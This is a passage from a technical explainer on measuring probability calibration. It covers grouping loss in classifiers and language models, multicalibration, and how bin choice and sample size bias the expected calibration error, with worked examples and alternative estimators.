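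AlexNet's low value doesn't make it a better model than ConvNeXt. The tree uses only the network's own features, and the features of a network that is right 12.6% of the time may contain little information about which answers are right.

Recalibration brought the calibration loss close to zero for every model but hardly changed the grouping loss. If a recalibration function turns S into S′, then

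grouping loss of S′ = grouping loss of S + E[Var(C | S′)]

The last term is never negative, so recalibration can't reduce grouping loss. The term is zero if the function maps different values to different outputs, and positive if it gives the same output for values with different observed frequencies. For example, replacing both of Forecaster 2's forecasts with 0.5 raises its grouping loss from 0 to 0.16.

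### Language models

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measured grouping loss in the confidence of language models. They used a database of facts to build about 30,000 questions about when people were born, who founded companies and who composed pieces of music. They obtained confidence either by asking the model for a probability or by checking how well its main answer agreed with its other answers to the same question.

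In one test, Mistral-7B gave the birth dates of 5,000 people, with confidence based on agreement. Its calibration curve was close to the diagonal overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss was only about 0.002. Grouping loss is an average over everyone, so a low value doesn't rule out serious errors for a small group. If 2% of cases are wrong by 0.3, they add just 0.0018.

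Grouping loss was much larger for Mistral-7B's stated confidence in its answers about composers. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary recalibration by isotonic regression with separate recalibration for each of eight groups of questions. A decision tree had formed these groups using the model's internal features.

| Mistral-7B on composers | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) |
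|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.285 | 0.947 | 0.096 |
| After ordinary recalibration | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| After recalibration by group | 0.266 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

The score above 1 shows that these numbers, like Kull and Flach's, count both classes, so they need to be halved for comparison with the earlier ones. Grouping loss falls in the last row partly because the same kind of tree both defines the groups and measures the loss. The fall in the Brier score is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how the groups are chosen. The method had no clear advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue.

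These were small open models, and the questions were narrow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studies the basic task of predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a language model is calibrated, all of its log loss above the irreducible minimum is grouping loss.

They found that pretrained models are close to calibrated. Recalibration reduced the log loss of 45 public checkpoints by less than 0.34%. For a family of small models that they trained, it removed less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss. If their recalibration corrected most of the miscalibration, nearly all the remaining reducible loss is grouping loss.

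Some of this error shows up when separately trained models disagree about the next token, because they can't all be right. The improvement from pooling their predictions measures that part. It misses errors that all the models share, just as the tree-based estimate misses differences within a region.

In the Pythia models, a tenfold increase in size cut the visible part to about 63% of its previous value and the invisible part to about 52%, so disagreement reveals a growing share of what larger models miss. The size of that share depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss of text, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues name as their main source of uncertainty.

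### Several labels for the same case

We can have the model output the spread of true probabilities instead of measuring it from outside. Ahdritz and colleagues define higher-order calibration for models that output a distribution over possible values of Q. Such a model is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases given the same distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Forecaster 1 could meet this standard without telling the types apart, by giving every case a distribution with half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1.

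Ahdritz and colleagues use the example of a model that estimates from an X-ray the probability that a bone needs a cast. The scans it assigns 50% might all be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not. With one label per scan, half of the labels are positive in both situations. With two independent labels per scan, the situations are easy to tell apart, because the labels often disagree on ambiguous scans but never on clear ones.

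The same method works for the running example. Suppose we could draw two independent outcomes for each case.

| Two outcomes for one case | If Q is 0.9 or 0.1 | If Q is always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Event both times | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| No event both times | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| One of each | 0.18 | 0.50 |

For both type A and type B, the two outcomes agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If every case had a probability of 0.5, they would agree only half the time. The event happens both times with probability Q², so the first row gives the average of Q². Subtracting the square of the average Q gives the variance of Q, 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16, which is Forecaster 1's grouping loss. The irreducible loss is half the disagreement rate, 0.18 / 2 = 0.09. We can calculate both losses without knowing which cases are type A.

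Two labels per case are enough to split the Brier score in this way. More generally, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that k labels per case give good estimates of the first k moments of the distribution of Q, and that the error in approximating full higher-order calibration shrinks like 1/√k. Log loss depends on the whole distribution, so splitting it generally takes more labels than splitting the Brier score.

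Repeated labels for an input have to be independent given that input. If the same doctor reads every scan twice and repeats the first answer each time, the labels always agree and even ambiguous scans look clear-cut. Several experts can label the same X-ray, and a large model can label the same input repeatedly to train a smaller one, but whether a patient develops a disease can be observed only once.

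*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) asks how many cases with two labels are necessary. It considers a model that states a mean m and a variance σ², and defines the error as

E|E[Y | m, σ²] − m| + E|E[Q² | m, σ²] − (m² + σ²)|

Forecaster 1's error would be |0.41 − 0.25| = 0.16 if it stated a variance of 0, and 0 if it stated a variance of 0.16.

Without further assumptions, estimates of this error may not improve with more data in the worst case. The paper therefore adds a little random noise to the model's outputs and measures the error of the noisy model. With n cases, the estimation error then shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no method can do better than 1/√n. Halving the estimation error therefore takes roughly four times as many cases. Fixed bins also give a 1/√n rate, but they measure the error of a model whose output is constant within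 each bin. The paper obtains the same rate for ordinary calibration of a noisy model, so checking the variance requires a second label per case but doesn't slow the rate.

Many systems already state a variance, such as the disagreement within a group of models, but the stated variance may not match the real one. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) tests this by sorting cases into bins and comparing the stated variance with the actual squared error of the individual predictions. Models with similar predictive performance differed substantially on this test, and ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee a good result.

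### Calibration within subgroups

Multicalibration strengthens calibration without requiring extra labels. Someone chooses a collection of subgroups, which may overlap, and the model must be calibrated within each of them:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, X in G) = s for every subgroup G and every stated probability s

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within subgroups, in 2018 out of a concern for fairness. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease model that is calibrated for the population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much.

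How demanding multicalibration is depends on the subgroups. If the 1,000 cases in the running example come from two hospitals, each with 250 cases of each type, Forecaster 1 is calibrated at both. If the subgroups are the types themselves, only Forecaster 2 can pass. Forecaster 1 fails because the event happens in 90% of type A cases and only 10% of type B cases.

Calibration within fine enough subgroups requires a model to discriminate, which ordinary calibration never does. Gopalan and Hu describe a general result of this kind. A predictor that is multicalibrated for a rich class of subgroups does at least about as well as the best rule in a related benchmark class, for a large family of loss functions at once.

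Subgroups are hard to choose for a language model because people ask it about almost anything. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that could be perfectly calibrated on average while being underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) therefore requires calibration within groups of similar questions and answers, but notes that what this guarantee means to a user depends largely on how finely the questions and answers are grouped.

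In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) found that multicalibration led to better decisions than ordinary recalibration and cost less than training the model further.

If the subgroups used for multicalibration are the same regions used to estimate grouping loss, a multicalibrated model has no variance between regions, so the estimated lower bound on grouping loss is zero. Differences within the regions may remain, and smaller regions soon contain too few cases to measure them well. With 1,000 test cases, 15 bins and 8 subgroups, each combination has about 8 cases on average, and an observed frequency based on 8 cases can have a standard error of about 0.17.

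### Why one label per case isn't enough

The smallest possible subgroup is a single case. If no two inputs are identical, as with most images and medical records, each case has only one outcome, which is consistent with any true probability strictly between 0 and 1.

As with the X-rays, adding more cases with one label each doesn't reveal the true probabilities. If half the cases are positive and nobody can find a pattern in which ones, every case might have a true probability of 0.5, or the input might determine every outcome through a rule too complicated for anyone to discover. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about minimising a loss. A high loss may mean that the outcomes are random, or only that the models under consideration can't predict them.

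Researchers can learn more about individual risks by assuming, for example, that patients with similar records have similar risks. The frequency of an outcome among similar patients is then evidence about each patient's risk, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption. Without such an assumption, the data put no useful upper limit on grouping loss. For example, a forecaster who always states 0.5 and is right on average has a calibration error of 0, but the grouping loss is 0 if every case is a coin flip and 0.25 if every case has a true probability of 0 or 1.

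## How bins and sample size change the calibration error

ECE estimates the true calibration error, which is the average gap between S and C in the whole population. Pooling cases in bins can make the error look smaller, but never larger. A finite sample usually makes it look larger, because observed frequencies differ from stated probabilities by chance even when a model is calibrated. To separate these effects, we first assume unlimited data, so that every observed frequency is exact.

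### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a classifier gives 100 cases a probability of 0.62, and the event happens in 70 of them. It gives another 100 cases a probability of 0.68, and the event happens in 60. The gap is 0.08 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.08. But ten equal-width bins put both groups in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where the mean stated probability is 0.65 and the event happens in 130 of 200 cases, which is also 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With fifteen equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.667 separates the groups, and the ECE is 0.08.

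Using more bins can hide miscalibration that fewer bins detect. For example, a classifier might predict 0.68 for each of 100 cases, 76 of which are events, and 0.72 for each of another 100, 64 of which are events. Ten equal-width bins separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.08. Fifteen bins pool them, so their errors cancel and the ECE is 0.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) gives a more extreme example. A model answers 450 questions with confidence 0.52 and gets them all wrong, and answers 550 with confidence 0.58 and gets them all right. If all the answers fall in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. The true calibration error is 0.465. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the model's AUROC for right answers is 1.

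Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can lower the true error but never raise it. For the usual ECE, the reason is the same inequality that keeps the difference between mean confidence and accuracy from exceeding ECE, now applied within each bin:

|E[S − C | bin]| ≤ E[|S − C| | bin]

The left side is the gap that ECE uses for the bin, and the right side is the bin's true calibration error. They are equal when all the gaps in the bin have the same sign. For the same reason, splitting bins into smaller ones cannot lower the ECE. Going from ten equal-width bins to twenty splits every bin in half, so it cannot lower the ECE either. The ECE could fall in the example above because going from ten bins to fifteen moves the boundaries.

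A fixed set of bins can miss a large calibration error entirely. Kumar and colleagues show that for any set of bins and any model whose outputs vary continuously from 0 to 1, some population gives a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. For example, all the stated probabilities could lie very close to 0.5 in one bin, with the event certain at half of those values and impossible at the rest.

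They also looked for hidden error in a real network, an ImageNet classifier (VGG16) with 64.3% accuracy. They recalibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the model's outputs, and then measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 equal-mass bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Some of that rise could come from sampling noise, which also grows with the number of bins.

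### Forecasts crowded near 1

Neural networks often give most of their answers a confidence close to 1. Nixon and colleagues point out that one or two of the usual 10 to 20 equal-width bins then account for most of the ECE.

With fifteen equal-width bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.94 and gets 95.5% of them right, and gives the other half 0.99 and gets 97.5% right. The mean confidence and the accuracy in the bin are both 0.965, so the ECE is 0. If each half had its own bin, the ECE would be 0.015. The single bin hides that the model gets 2.5% of its most confident answers wrong, two and a half times the 1% that a confidence of 0.99 implies.

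Equal-mass binning would put these two groups of answers in different bins. But, as Nixon and colleagues acknowledge, an equal-mass bin has to cover a very wide range where there are few predictions, and errors can cancel across that range.

Language models that state their confidence as a number create a similar problem, because they mostly use two or three round values such as 95 and 100. Ten equal-width bins put 95 and 100 in the same bin, while twenty bins separate them if a value on a boundary belongs to the lower bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on the exam MMLU differed by up to about 13% (relative) between 10 and 20 bins. With so few values, we can avoid the problem by giving each its own bin.

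### A tiny change that moves the error by almost one half

Even without bins, the true calibration error can jump when the forecasts barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common inputs, a and b, where the event never happens for a and always happens for b.

| Stated for a | Stated for b | True calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
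|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If two equally common inputs have outcomes 0 and 1, a forecaster who assigns both a probability of 0.5 is calibrated. Moving each forecast by 0.01 toward its outcome raises the calibration error to 0.49, although the forecasts now rank the inputs perfectly and the Brier score is slightly better. The error rises because even a tiny change gives the two inputs different forecasts, so the observed frequency for each forecast is 0 or 1 instead of 0.5.

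Binned ECE depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. With an odd number, such as 15, the predictions 0.49 and 0.51 both fall in the middle bin, and the ECE is 0. With an even number, such as 10, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them, and the ECE is 0.49.

The same thing happens in the running example. A forecaster who states 0.51 for type A and 0.49 for type B has a calibration error of 0.39. Rounding those forecasts to one decimal place makes them identical to Forecaster 1's, which lowers the calibration error to 0 and the AUROC from 0.9 to 0.5.

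Błasiok and colleagues consider this jump a flaw. They measure miscalibration as the distance between the forecasts and those of the nearest calibrated forecaster, which is only 0.01 here. They expect ECE to greatly overstate this distance for neural networks that give every case a different probability. But the nearest calibrated forecaster here gives every case a probability of 0.5, so it cannot discriminate between them. The ECE of 0.49 is how far recalibration would move the forecasts to match the observed frequencies. It is large because the forecasts separate the cases much better than their values suggest.

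### The noise floor

Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated but the test set is finite. In a bin of 100 cases, all with a stated probability close to 0.8, the event will rarely happen exactly 80 times. The observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. It is approximately normal, so its expected distance from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which gives an expected gap of about 0.032. Positive and negative gaps in different bins don't cancel, because ECE averages absolute values.

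For N cases in bins of n_b cases each, with stated probabilities close to p_b, the expected ECE of a calibrated model is approximately

Σ_b (n_b / N) × √(2/π) × √(p_b(1 − p_b) / n_b)

If there are B equal-mass bins and all the stated probabilities are close to p, this simplifies to

√( 2p(1 − p)B / (πN) )

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives the general formula and gives a rule of thumb that the approximation is reliable when each bin has at least five expected events and five expected non-events. The table shows this noise floor for 1,500 cases.

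| Stated probability near | 1 bin | 5 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

An ECE of 3% measured on 1,500 cases with 15 bins could come from a perfectly calibrated model, because sampling noise alone can produce an error that large. Quadrupling the number of cases with the same bins only halves the ECE expected from noise.

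The 2026 paper shows how closely a measured ECE can follow the floor. Its networks were trained to infer unknown settings of simulated systems, including a queue. On 1,000 test cases from the queue, the ECE of their probabilities rose from 0.025 to 0.059 as the number of bins rose from 5 to 50, while the floor rose from 0.019 to 0.056. At every number of bins tested, the ECE stayed within the range that would contain 95% of results for a calibrated model.

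Collecting more data doesn't eliminate the calibration error expected from a perfectly calibrated model if the bins become narrower at the same rate. For such a model, a bin of 100 cases with stated probabilities near 0.8 has an expected gap of 3.2 percentage points whether the test set has 1,500 cases or 1.5 million. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for a measure that weights bins by their width instead of their number of cases. If the number of cases per bin stays bounded over some range of stated probabilities while the bins shrink, the model's expected error doesn't go to zero.

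### How the noise floor distorts comparisons

The noise floor depends on each model's predicted probabilities, so we can't ignore it when comparing models. In the table, a calibrated model with confidences near 0.95 has about half the floor of one with confidences near 0.8, so a more accurate model can appear better calibrated when both are perfectly calibrated.

Equally accurate models can have different floors too. Suppose two calibrated models each answer 1,500 questions and are right 80% of the time. One assigns every answer a confidence of 0.8, so all its answers fall in one bin and its expected ECE is 0.8%. The other assigns confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 300 answers each. Its confidence is far more informative, but its expected ECE with 15 equal-width bins is higher, at 1.5%. The same tendency to favor constant forecasts makes ECE untruthful on small samples.

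Noise also affects the ECE of well-calibrated models more than that of poorly calibrated ones. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the cases in every bin, and its confidence is too high by the same amount everywhere. With 1,500 cases, the expected ECE is as follows.

| True calibration error | Expected ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | Expected ECE, one bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
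| 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When the true gap is large, chance makes the measured gap bigger in some bins and smaller in others, and the average hardly changes. When the true gap is zero, any deviation raises the ECE. With 15 bins, a model with a true error of 2% therefore looks almost the same as a calibrated one. (One bin works well here only because every gap has the same sign.)

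This makes it hard to judge how much a recalibration method has helped. If the method removes a true error of 10%, the expected ECE with 15 bins falls only from 10.0% to 3.2%, so the measured gain is 6.8 percentage points. Gruber and Buettner use an approximation to the expected ECE to show that the estimated ECE falls as the test set grows, most steeply for well-calibrated models. The measured benefit of recalibration therefore changes with the size of the test set.

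### Simulations where the true error is known

Researchers usually can't check an ECE against the true calibration error, because they don't know the true error. Roelofs and colleagues solved this by simulation. They fitted a smooth distribution of confidences and a smooth calibration curve, which gives C for every S, to the outputs of each of ten image classifiers. From each fitted model, they could calculate the true calibration error. They then drew many artificial test sets from each model and compared the estimates with the true value, using the root-mean-square version of the error.

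One simulation used a perfectly calibrated model with the confidences of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It estimated the calibration error on a million test sets of 200 cases each, using 15 equal-width bins. The estimates were systematically far above the true value of 0.

The bias can also be negative. For a miscalibrated model, a few wide bins and a large test set give too low an estimate, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin and there is too little sampling noise to offset this. Many narrow bins and a small test set give too high an estimate. Roelofs and colleagues found that each sample size has a number of bins with the smallest bias, and that this number grows with the sample. The number also depends on the distribution of confidences and the calibration curve, so no default suits every model.

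With 200 cases, an estimated calibration error of 12% could mean a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the stated probabilities were distributed. With 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be wrong by two percentage points. Such errors are a problem for methods that train a network to reduce its calibration error on batches of 128 examples, an approach Roelofs and colleagues call potentially flawed.

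The bias can also change which recalibration method a researcher chooses. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression on each of the ten classifiers. For only three of the ten, choosing by the usual estimate led to the same method as choosing by their best fit of the true calibration error. That fit is also an estimate, but it doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

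### Equal-width or equal-mass bins

In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins, but the 2026 paper on simulators found that equal-mass bins have a systematically higher noise floor. The results are compatible because Roelofs and colleagues average squared gaps, while the 2026 paper averages absolute gaps.

For a calibrated model, the expected squared gap in a bin is p_b(1 − p_b) / n_b. Weighting by the bin's share of the cases, n_b / N, cancels n_b:

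expected squared error = Σ_b p_b(1 − p_b) / N

When the calibration error uses squared gaps, sampling noise in a bin with one case contributes as much on average as in a bin with a thousand cases at the same probability p. If most confidences are near 1, equal-width binning produces several nearly empty bins in the middle of the range, where p(1 − p) is large, and these can dominate the result. With absolute gaps, a nearly empty bin contributes very little.

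Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and 990 of 1,000 cases have a stated probability near 0.98. The other ten cases fall one in each of ten lower bins, where p(1 − p) is about 0.2.

| Expected error of a calibrated model | Equal-width bins | Ten equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square version | about 0.045 | about 0.015 |
| Absolute version | about 0.008 | about 0.011 |

Equal-mass bins are much better for root-mean-square calibration error and slightly worse for absolute calibration error. The usual ECE uses absolute gaps, so the reason to use equal-mass bins for it is more to prevent cancellation than to reduce noise.

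The formula also applies to the VGG16 result. If p(1 − p) averages 0.15, noise alone gives a calibrated model a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.009 with 15 bins and 25,000 images, and about 0.024 with 100 bins. Only the rise in measured error that remains after subtracting this noise is evidence of cancellation.

### Rankings that change with the bins

Most papers use ECE to rank models or methods, so a bias would do little harm if it left the ranking unchanged. Nixon and colleagues tested this by ranking eight recalibration methods on one CIFAR-10 classifier with 32 versions of calibration error. The versions differed in the type of bins, the use of absolute or squared gaps, and which probabilities they counted. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one version.

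Switching only the type of bins changed the ranking considerably. Temperature scaling ranked first by the usual ECE with equal-width bins and fifth with equal-mass bins.

They also varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 in steps of 10 and measured how well the rankings agreed. The average agreement was 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Equal-mass bins gave more stable rankings, but these still changed a good deal.

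Part of the disagreement may come from comparing methods whose differences are smaller than the noise. The ECE of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 was 0.70%. With 10,000 test images, 15 equal-mass bins and confidences near 0.95, a calibrated model would also have an ECE of about 0.7% from sampling noise alone. ECE can't reliably rank several methods this close to calibration, whichever bins are used.

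Nixon and colleagues also computed the error separately for each class, which prevents overconfidence in one class from cancelling underconfidence in another. On ImageNet, histogram binning cut the usual ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the per-class error fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. They interpret the difference as error that ECE misses. But ImageNet's validation set has only about 50 images per class, so much of the per-class error must be noise.

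Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that the choice of bins also lets an analyst fudge the results, intentionally or not, and that this is especially awkward for regulators who want a single standard.

### Seeing an error and being able to detect it

Wide bins can hide an error because opposite deviations within a bin cancel out, while narrow bins can reveal it but give very noisy estimates. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyzes this trade-off for models that predict a full distribution for a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each outcome, we can calculate the probability the model gave to values below it. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so equal-width bins should hold roughly equal numbers of them. Kipnis defines the calibration error ε as the total absolute difference from an even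 spread.

With N cases and B bins, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is approximately

u = Nε² / √(2B)

Here ε is the part of the error that remains after binning. For the error of this size that is hardest to detect, the best possible test has false alarm and miss probabilities that add up to 2Φ(−u/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Once the bins are narrow enough to reveal the error, adding more only lowers u.

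In Kipnis's example, the density of the values rises and falls by 20% around the even level in 50 regular cycles, which gives ε = 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin covers exactly one cycle, so the ups and downs cancel and the visible error is 0. With 200 bins, the whole error is visible. For 5,000 cases, u is about 4.1 and the two error probabilities add up to about 0.04. With 2,000 bins, the whole error is still visible, but the sum rises to about 0.52, which is too high for a useful test. By Kipnis's formula, keeping the sum at 0.1 or below requires no more than 303 bins.

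The exact numbers don't carry over to classifiers, where the noise also depends on the stated probabilities. To use the formula, the tester must also decide in advance how small an error is worth detecting. If the tester doesn't know how quickly the error oscillates, even the largest number of bins the formula allows may be too small to reveal the error.

### Why no estimator is accurate for every model

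If a model can output any probability within some range, no estimator of its calibration error is accurate for every possible population, however large the sample, so a better estimator cannot eliminate the trade-off.

The obstacle is the same as for grouping loss, except that here the stated probabilities never repeat. A model might state probabilities that all lie very close to 0.5. If each outcome is a separate fair coin flip, the model is almost perfectly calibrated. But if a single coin flip for each stated probability fixes the outcome of every case with that value, C is 0 or 1 everywhere and the calibration error is almost 0.5.

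If no stated probability occurs twice in a sample, the sample looks the same for both populations, so any estimate of the calibration error must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of this result for the mean squared gap E[(S − C)²], adapted from Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024). If the model's possible outputs include an interval around some value c, then for any estimator and any sample size there are populations where the estimator's average error is at least c(1 − c)/2, or arbitrarily close to it. The same argument gives this bound. If a fraction c of the values always have the event and the rest never do, the mean squared gap is c(1 − c), while in the calibrated population it is 0. An estimator with the same average in both populations must be wrong by at least half the difference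 in one of them. For c = 0.5, the bound is 0.125.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that, for any fixed model and population, an estimator that compares neighbouring cases converges to the true calibration error as the sample grows. But no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every model and population. This problem disappears when a model predicts only a few distinct values, as the four forecasters do, because each value then occurs often enough to estimate its observed frequency.

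### What smoothness and monotonicity buy

We can rule out the coin-toss population by assuming that C doesn't jump up and down as S changes. One such assumption limits the total variation of the gap C − S, which is the sum of all its rises and falls as S goes from 0 to 1. If this total is V, the average of Chatterjee and Barber's estimator is within (V + 1)/N of the true mean squared gap. The estimator's random error shrinks more slowly, like 1/√N.

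If C never falls as S rises (monotonicity), C and S can each rise by at most 1 in total, so V is at most 2. With 1,500 cases, the estimator's average is then within 3/1,500 = 0.002 of the true value.

The same assumption limits how much calibration error binning can miss. Within a bin, cancellation can reduce the measured error by at most half the difference between the largest and smallest values of C − S. These differences add up to at most V over all the bins, and each of B equal-mass bins holds a fraction 1/B of the cases. The ECE with unlimited data is therefore at most V/(2B) below the true calibration error. For a monotone curve, this bound is 1/B, or 0.067 with 15 bins and 0.01 with 100. The example with 0.62 and 0.68 at the start of this section breaks the assumption, since the observed frequency falls from 0.7 to 0.6 as the stated probability rises.

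Roelofs and colleagues argue that monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for models trained by maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a classifier. With unlimited data, such a model should have a concave ROC curve, which is equivalent to having a calibration curve that never falls. They attribute most observed exceptions to small samples or to differences between the training and test data, and they assume those differences are negligible, so monotonicity is a less safe assumption on data unlike the training data. Kumar and colleagues note that nobody can verify smoothness, because a finite sample without repeated values is always consistent with a curve that jumps between the sampled values.

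## Estimators that repair or replace fixed bins

Wide bins hide errors that cancel, narrow bins add noise, and no estimator avoids this trade-off for every possible model. Several estimators do better than the usual ECE on realistic models. All of them use the predicted probability and the outcome for each test case. Some keep the bins and correct for noise, while others sort the cases, smooth them or fit a curve.

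### Subtracting the noise

The debiased estimator keeps the bins but subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance alone would produce:

Σ_b (n_b / n) × [ (s_b − c_b)² − c_b(1 − c_b) / (n_b − 1) ]

The subtracted term estimates the sampling variance of the observed frequency c_b. In the earlier example with three bins and 1,000 questions, the squared gaps average 0.0037 and the corrections average 0.0006, so the root-mean-square error falls from 0.061 to 0.056. For a calibrated model, the corrected terms average zero, so the estimate can be negative.

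The correction comes from meteorology, and Kumar and colleagues worked out how much data it saves. To estimate the squared error to within half its true value, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins, B, for the uncorrected estimator and to √B for the debiased one. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore multiplies the requirement by about 100 without the correction and by about 10 with it. The proof assumes that every bin holds at least half of an equal share of the cases, which equal-mass bins roughly guarantee.

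They also tested the estimator on a recalibrated CIFAR-10 classifier, taking the calibration error on 7,000 images as the true value and estimating it from smaller samples. The debiased estimates were closer to that value, especially with small samples or 100 bins per class.

The correction works for squared gaps but has no exact counterpart for the absolute gaps in the usual ECE. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, prove that no unbiased estimator of the absolute error exists, even for a forecaster who always states 0.5. If the event has probability θ, the expected value of any estimator on n cases is a polynomial in θ. The true error, |θ − 0.5|, has a corner at 0.5, which no polynomial can match. The squared error, (θ − 0.5)², is a polynomial, so its bias can be removed. Kumar and colleagues also propose what they call a heuristic correction for absolute gaps, which did well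 in their experiments but has no guarantee.

Debiasing does not correct cancellation. In the earlier example with stated probabilities of 0.62 and 0.68, the debiased error with ten equal-width bins is still about 0.

### Letting the data choose the bins

The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues chooses the number of bins automatically. It tries one equal-mass bin, then two, then three, and so on, as long as the observed frequencies never fall from one bin to the next. At the first fall, it stops and computes the calibration error with the last number of bins that passed. The reasoning is that the true calibration curve should never fall, so a fall must be noise from bins that are too narrow.

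In simulations fitted to real image classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, but the debiased estimator was less biased for perfectly calibrated models.

The sweep also led to better choices of recalibration method, matching the choice based on the fitted true error for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard ECE. The fitted curves were themselves monotone, so the comparison may slightly favour the sweep.

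If the true curve falls, the sweep can miss the calibration error entirely. When Forecaster 4 states probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the observed frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Two bins already violate the rule, so the sweep goes back to one bin, where the mean forecast and the frequency are both 0.5. It therefore reports an error of 0, although the true calibration error is 0.8.

Isotonic regression uses the same assumption to place the bin boundaries as well. Its pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sorts the cases by stated probability and merges neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan based a reliability diagram on this method in 2021.

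| Stated probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The only fall is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the algorithm pools those two cases. The diagram plots the fitted frequencies against the stated probabilities. Dimitriadis and Gneiting point out that each horizontal stretch can be read as a bin whose width the data determined. Nobody has to choose the number of bins, and the curve provably converges to the true curve as the sample grows, provided that the true curve never falls.

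The average gap in the example is 0.17, although these outcomes could easily occur with a calibrated model. The curve follows the noise because it is fitted to the same cases that are used to measure its distance from the diagonal. For Forecaster 4, the curve is flat at 0.5, which reduces the apparent error from 0.8 to 0.4.

Isotonic regression is also a recalibration method. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull argue in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) that any recalibration method can estimate calibration error if we fit it to the test set and measure how far it moves the forecasts. The usual ECE fits a function that is constant within each bin, so on this view its upward bias is a result of overfitting.

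### Smoothing the residuals

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, replaces the bins with a moving average. It takes the residual Y − S of each case, places it at the stated probability S, and spreads it out with a bell-shaped curve of width σ. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if they are close together compared with σ. The measure is the total area between the smoothed curve and zero, ignoring sign. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains two further details. The bell curve is reflected at 0 and 1 so that nothing spills over the edges, and σ is set equal to the resulting error itself, which a short search finds. (The same review warns of another measure called smooth ECE, which smooths the outcomes with a fixed width of 0.01.)

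Smooth ECE does not depend on bin boundaries. With unlimited data, it is about 0.04 for the example with forecasts of 0.62 and 0.68, where binned ECE was 0 with ten bins and 0.08 with fifteen. When two forecasts of 0.50 become 0.49 and 0.51, smooth ECE rises only to about 0.06, compared with the earlier jump to 0.49 in binned ECE.

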